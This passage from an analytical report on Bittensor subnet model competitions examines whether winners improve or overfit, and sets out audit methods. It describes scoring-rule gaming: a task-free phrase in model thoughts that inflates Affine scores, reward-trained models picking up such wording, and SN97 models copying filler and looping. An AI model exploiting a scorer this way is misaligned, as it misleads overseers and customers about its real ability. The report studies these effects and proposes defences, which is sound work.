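The incumbent's phrase raised the teacher's score by 0.0084, with a standard error of 0.0023, and closed the whole gap with the incumbent. Most of the teacher's poor result therefore seems to come from the missing phrase rather than from worse reasoning. The experimenter, however, concluded that training a model to copy the teacher's thoughts perfectly would lower its score, because those thoughts lead to one action and don't make the teacher's other likely actions easier to predict.

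The phrase improved the score on only 123 of 299 turns. It reduced the teacher's best gain per turn from 0.046 to 0.040. But it raised the average gain from 0.005 to 0.015, because it helped with actions that the thought would otherwise have made less likely. It probably works by making clear that the thinking is over and a command comes next.

This is the clearest evidence that miners can game the scoring rule in Affine's duels. A sentence with no information about the task added four times the minimum winning margin to a score. If it raises the incumbent's score as much as the teacher's, it accounts for about half or more of the incumbent's score. Nobody has measured this directly by scoring the incumbent's thoughts without any such phrase.

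The leading models all use such a phrase, so it no longer gives any of them an advantage over the others, but a newcomer with better reasoning and no phrase would probably lose. The incumbent's phrase is 143 characters long, so it could meet the 80-character minimum for a thought by itself, unless Affine removes such phrases before counting.

Miners may have ended up with such a phrase without intending to cheat. *uni a2af2bcf* trained a model with Affine's score as the reward, plus a penalty for thoughts of 220 characters or more. This training reinforces any wording that raises the score, whether or not it helps with the task. The resulting model led the incumbent by 0.0019 on 160 turns, short of the 0.0030 it needed.

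Affine could remove most of the phrase's value by adding a standard phrase to every thought and comparing the result with the phrase alone, instead of with an empty thought:

aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | z + phrase) − log P(yᵢ | phrase)

A thought would then earn points only for what it adds beyond the phrase. The organiser would need to test other phrases regularly, because miners would look for one that still helped.

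### A candidate made mostly from the incumbent

The September corpus contains three kinds of action: computer commands, calls to other tools, and final answers in a box. This widens the test distribution, but a challenger can still win without improving on all three.

*sn120-ring-r34-3085* on Hugging Face is a candidate made by merging existing models. The merge starts with a rival's model, moves its weights 85% of the way towards the incumbent's, and adds 30% of the change from a small adapter. For example, if a weight is 2.0 in the rival's model and 3.0 in the incumbent, it becomes 2.85 before the adapter's change is added. The rival's model came from an archived copy, which *affine-ark-b05270399e4f* (2026) on Featherless describes as unmodified and kept because models on the leaderboard routinely disappear.

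In its maker's test, the candidate led the incumbent by 0.0024, or 3.3 standard errors, and so cleared the required 0.002. The lead varied greatly between kinds of action:

| Kind of action | Average lead per turn |
|---|---|
| Computer commands | 0.0003 |
| Tool calls | 0.0068 |
| Boxed answers | 0.0048 |

If the overall lead is a plain average over turns, computer commands made up between 55% and 69% of the test but contributed at most a tenth of the lead. A customer who wants an agent to work at the command line would gain almost nothing from this new winner. Publishing the lead for each kind of action would let customers see that.

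Some of the lead may come from sampling settings rather than the merged weights. Affine sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, but takes two other sampling settings from a file the miner submits. The challenger's file restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together have 60% of the probability, and to no more than 20 of them. If the incumbent used looser settings, the challenger could have gained from more predictable wording. Running both models with the same settings would separate this effect from that of the weights.

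## Test whether winners are better outside the market

Scores on a subnet can rise for months while its models become no more useful. Detecting this requires external tests that don't affect payment. Testing only the latest winner isn't enough, because the model that miners started from may have scored just as well. An audit has to measure how much the winners improved on the paid test and how much of that improvement carried over to the external tests.

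### How to run the audit

1. List what customers will use the models for, and choose several tests of those abilities. Their items should come from sources that the paid test doesn't use, and at least one test should be private.
2. Before the first entry arrives, write down the tests, the number of questions, the prompts and the settings, and publish a hash of that document.
3. Save the starting model and every tenth or twentieth winner.
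4. Run all of them under the same settings, together with the best free model of similar size.
5. Score the same models on items that the market has already used, and on new items from the same source.
6. Compare the gains since the starting model on all these tests.

Writing the plan down early stops the organiser from dropping tests that turn out badly or picking a weak rival afterwards. The team behind Covenant-72B, the model that miners on SN3 trained together, chose the main rival model during training. According to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, the team picked K2, an open model of similar size, because K2's makers had published copies from different stages of training. This let the team compare the two models at similar points.

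Test settings can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that AI companies publish coding scores with very little information about prompts, tools or sampling, which makes the scores hard to compare.

Running both models through the same testing program doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. CortexLM's *Teutonic-1-Chat-Preview* compares its chat model with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. In the first published version, Qwen scored about 21% on MMLU-Pro because CortexLM had used the wrong chat template and a length limit that cut Qwen off in the middle of its reasoning. After a correction on 1 September 2026, Qwen scored 73.2%. CortexLM's model scores 69.8%, so these errors would have turned a deficit of 3.4 points into a lead of about 49. An auditor can catch such errors by first checking that well-known models get roughly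 the scores their makers report.

The subnet's owner shouldn't run the audit alone. External scores don't directly affect miners' pay, but good scores may raise the price of the subnet's token, and the owner receives a share of the emission in that token.

### What each kind of overfitting looks like

Suppose the latest winner scores 10 points more than the starting model on the items that the market used for payment. The other gains show where those 10 points came from:

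| Explanation | Used items | New items, same source | Experts' marks on the new items | External tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample overfitting | +10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distribution overfitting | +10 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Scoring-rule gaming | +10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Real improvement | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

For the fourth column, experts mark the answers without seeing the automatic scores. The external tests also need a different scoring method from the paid test, because if both use a grader that favours long answers, padding will look like improvement.

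Actual results will usually be a mixture. An external score can also look flat without overfitting, for example because the test is too small to detect a gain. If two models get different results on 10% of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1 point with 1,000 questions and 3.2 points with 100. A real gain of 3 points would show up clearly on the larger test but not on the smaller one.

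Saving winners at regular intervals helps the organiser find when overfitting began. If the first 50 winners improved on both the paid test and the outside tests, but the next 50 improved only on the paid test, the organiser should have changed the paid test about halfway through.

### Subnet 9's winners on unpaid text

In 2024, Macrocosmos and colleagues published perplexities for SN9 on three corpora. Only one of the three affected each winner's pay, so the results allow a small audit of this kind. The table converts the perplexities to log losses and subtracts the SN9 model's loss from its rival's, so a positive number means the SN9 model was better.

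| SN9 model and rival | WikiText-103 | Falcon RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million parameters, against GPT-2 Large | +0.20 | +0.43 (paid) | +0.25 |
| 700 million parameters, against Phi-2 | −0.48 | −0.02 (paid) | −0.23 |
| 7 billion parameters, against Falcon-7B | −0.08 | −0.21 | +0.15 (paid) |
| 7 billion parameters, against Mistral-7B | −0.36 | −0.40 | −0.18 (paid) |

The smaller model's lead over GPT-2 Large was about half as large on the unpaid corpora as on RefinedWeb, the paid one, which suggests a real improvement plus some overfitting to the paid distribution. The same model came close to Phi-2, a Microsoft model almost four times its size, only on RefinedWeb. Macrocosmos and colleagues call that result remarkable, but on WikiText the model's perplexity was 62% higher than Phi-2's.

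SN9's larger model beat Falcon-7B only on the corpus that determined miners' pay, but Falcon's training on RefinedWeb makes that comparison uneven. Mistral-7B is a useful second comparison because, as far as outsiders know, its developers didn't build it around any of the three corpora. SN9's model lost to Mistral on all three, but came closest on the corpus that determined pay.

Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, make each of these numbers uncertain. Perplexity is an average per token, so a model that splits the same text into more tokens gets a lower perplexity without predicting the text any better. If SN9's larger model used 5% more tokens than Falcon for the same text, adjusting for the difference would cut its lead on FineWeb-Edu from 0.15 to 0.04. If it used 5% fewer, the adjustment would put it narrowly ahead on WikiText.

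But such a difference would shift the results on all three corpora in the same direction, so it probably doesn't explain why the model did best on the paid one. An auditor can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of tokens.

SN9's loss curve for the larger models also shows why the external tests must stay the same throughout. Macrocosmos and colleagues note that the curve drops suddenly when the market changed its corpus. Mistral-7B's perplexity is 21% lower on FineWeb-Edu than on RefinedWeb, so much of the drop may have come from easier text.

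These comparisons don't measure what the miners added over time, because GPT-2 Large and Falcon-7B were competing models, not starting points. Measuring that would require running the last winner from before the corpus changed and a later winner on all three corpora.

### How much Affine-I's low scores can show

Affine-I's comparison with Qwen3-32B comes closer to a proper audit, since TAO Daily treats Qwen3-32B as the model that the competition started from. After a week of competition, Affine-I led on six of eight tests:

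| Test | Affine-I | Qwen3-32B | Task counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Rebench | 5.26% | 0.00% | 1 and 0 of 19, or 2 and 0 of 38 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 10.34% | 2.34% | 30 of 290 and 7 of 299, or 3 of 29 and 3 of 128 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 5.62% | 3.37% | 5 and 3 of 89 |
| HumanEval | 82.32% | 81.71% | 135 and 134 of 164 |
| Tau2 Bench | 38.12% | 34.76% | unclear |
| BrowseComp+ | 4.83% | 3.49% | unclear |

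TAO Daily doesn't give the number of tasks or the uncertainty, so the last column is reconstructed from the percentages. Other counts are possible.

TAO Daily calls the SWE-Rebench result the one "that matters most" because this benchmark keeps adding new software tasks, which makes memorisation harder. But Affine-I's 5.26% score may be a single solved task out of 19. If the two models were equally good and only one solved a task, that one would be Affine-I half the time. With one success in 19, Affine-I's true success rate could be from 0.1% to 26%. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only if Affine-I solved about five tasks and the other model solved none, which would take 95 tasks at this success rate.

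The Terminal-Bench lead is probably two tasks. An equally good model would lead by at least that much 25% to 36% of the time, depending on how many tasks both models solved. On HumanEval, the difference is one problem.

SWE-Bench Multilingual could be much stronger evidence. If the models attempted nearly all of its 300 tasks, Affine-I solved about 23 more than the other model, a lead of four standard errors. But no single task count up to 300 produces both reported percentages. One figure may be a misprint, or the testers may have excluded failed runs and so scored the models on different tasks. If Affine-I solved 3 of 29 tasks and the other model solved 3 of 128, the lead would be 1.4 standard errors.

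TAO Daily sets aside the two tests that Qwen3-32B won, BBH and MCP Agent Bench, as not yet suitable for strong claims. That may be right, but the reader can't tell whether anyone decided this before seeing the scores. If the two models were equally good, Affine-I would still win at least six of eight independent tests 14% of the time.

Low scores can still distinguish two models, but only with many tasks. Separating a 5% success rate from a 2% rate by two standard errors takes about 300 tasks per model. An easier test of the same skill, on which both models solve about half the tasks, would also show whether the gain extends beyond a few lucky cases.

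### Covenant-72B against conventionally trained models

Covenant-72B is a useful contrast because Gauntlet paid its miners for updates that reduced the loss on web text, rather than having them compete to submit the best whole model. Benchmark scores had no effect on payment. *Covenant-72B* compares the model with two that conventional teams trained in data centres. It runs the same tests on all three with the same program and no worked examples in the prompt.

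| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| PIQA | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| Average | 69.6% | 69.3% | 71.3% |

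On average, Covenant-72B matched K2 and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on about 80% more text. This is good evidence that paying miners to reduce loss can produce general ability. It doesn't show that the market trained the model more efficiently than a company would have, because, as the paper acknowledges, the models also differed in their data, tokenizers and training methods.

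Covenant-72B gained its lead on MMLU in a final phase of training on 14.2 billion tokens of selected data, about 1.3% of the total. Its MMLU score rose from 62.5% to 67.1% in that phase, while none of the other six scores changed by more than 0.8 points. About 27% of the selected data consisted of instructions and answers, so practice with the format of test questions may explain part of the rise, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with other models. The organisers chose this data, so they deserve at least some of the credit for the MMLU result.

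Clark, who has no part in the project, judges from the paper's scores that Covenant-72B matches a model Facebook released in 2023, and calls Covenant-72B "a bit old fashioned in 2026". Clark did not rerun the tests. Covenant-72B was trained on about 160 processors at a time, while companies train leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands.

### Teutonic-I and the origin of its weights

Covenant AI, the company behind the run, left SN3 four days before Teutonic replaced it, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer*. Teutonic also bases payment on loss, but it pays for whole models. Teutonic-I, which dendriteholdings published as its best model, averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, while the much larger Covenant-72B averaged 57.6%. Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on every benchmark except HellaSwag.

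Quasar 10B, which has the same type of architecture, is a more telling comparison. It averaged 43.3%, but that includes a zero on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, possibly only because it didn't give its answers in the required form. Without that test, Teutonic-I still led by an average of 17 points. Dendriteholdings doesn't say which model the contest started from. If it was Quasar 10B, this lead would be the largest gain on unpaid tests that any of these markets has shown.

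Teutonic-I also has the same overall shape as Qwen3.5-9B. Both use full attention in eight layers and a form that takes less compute in 24. Attention is the mechanism that relates words to one another. The two models also have the same width and number of attention heads. These details appear in *Qwen3.5 9B*, a page for a compressed copy of the Qwen model. CortexLM describes its chat model, a later member of the Teutonic line, as continuing the Qwen3.5 architecture.

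A shared design is a good reason to check for shared weights, though it doesn't prove them, since anyone can copy a published design and train it from scratch. On an open market, a miner could convert a strong public model to the required format and take first place with little training. The winner would be better than its predecessor on every test, but customers could have had most of that ability for free.

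An auditor can determine whether one model is a converted copy of another by comparing their weights. A copy's weights usually stay close to the original's even after further training, while the weights of two models that started from separate random weights have almost no correlation. The auditor should also run Qwen3.5-9B's base model on the same 11 tests.

No one has independently reproduced Teutonic-I's scores, and dendriteholdings doesn't document the prompts, the training data or any check for test questions in that data. It also gives results for only one winner. Scores for, say, every twentieth of the 203 winners would show whether the models improved steadily during the contest or jumped in ability when one miner introduced something new.

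CortexLM's chat model beat Qwen3.5-9B by 20.4 points on MATH-500 in the corrected comparison. This is weak evidence about the miners, because CortexLM had trained the model further, with rewards for correct mathematics answers in a particular format.

### The case that miners mainly raise scores

The best evidence comes from the developers of SN97, who had little reason to invent a failure of their own market. Earlier versions used the same questions every round. According to unarbos, miners fitted their models to those questions and posted high scores, while their results stayed flat on GSM8K (mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), which were outside the paid test. unarbos gives no figures, but this is the pattern we would expect from sample overfitting.

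A different problem had appeared by April 2026, when SN97 paid miners for matching the large model's choice of words. A small model could do well by copying filler such as "wait, let me reconsider" without ever reaching an answer. On 17 April the developers found an entry that looped for 4,096 tokens when a user wrote "Hi". It did worse on every reasoning test than the original 4-billion-parameter model had before any fine-tuning, so miners had damaged the ability that customers wanted.

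SN97 now runs that kind of check regularly by including an untuned model, Qwen3.5-4B, in every round. It also generates new questions from a block's hash. But several of the new paid tests imitate GSM8K and HumanEval, so those two benchmarks are no longer properly external. If SN97's winners now improve on them, the reason could be practice with the format, so its auditors need tests that the paid questions don't resemble.

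Larger models and fresh text don't remove the risk, as SN9's 7-billion-parameter winner and the stock phrases on Affine showed.

### The case that competition improves models

Competition is most likely to produce something useful when the paid task is nearly the same as the customer's task. Score (SN44), a market for computer vision, reports that its 19 MB model detected vehicles more accurately than GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and four specialised vision models on UA-DETRAC, a public collection of traffic footage. It also ran 9 to 130 times as fast on a cheap processor, according to TAO Daily's *How a 19MB Bittensor Model Outperformed GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, and Grok*.

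These are the operator's own results, and large general models are a weak baseline for such a narrow task. A customer would also want a comparison with an ordinary small detector trained on the same footage, and a test on the customer's own cameras. The model's speed and size are harder to fake, though, and they matter to anyone running it on hundreds of cameras.

Two other results support this case. Gradients achieved lower losses than commercial services, although the market chose its winners partly by loss. SN9's model, which is smaller than GPT-2 Large, kept its lead over that model on text that didn't count toward miners' pay.

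For general language models, the gains that look largest are also the hardest to credit to miners, because nobody has published a full series of winners from a known starting point. Teutonic has made the miners' contribution easier to test with Teutonic-II, whose starting model has random weights and so can only guess on a multiple-choice test. Any ability in a later winner must come from the miners' training or from weights they took from another model. Comparing the winner with public models of similar design would help to tell which.
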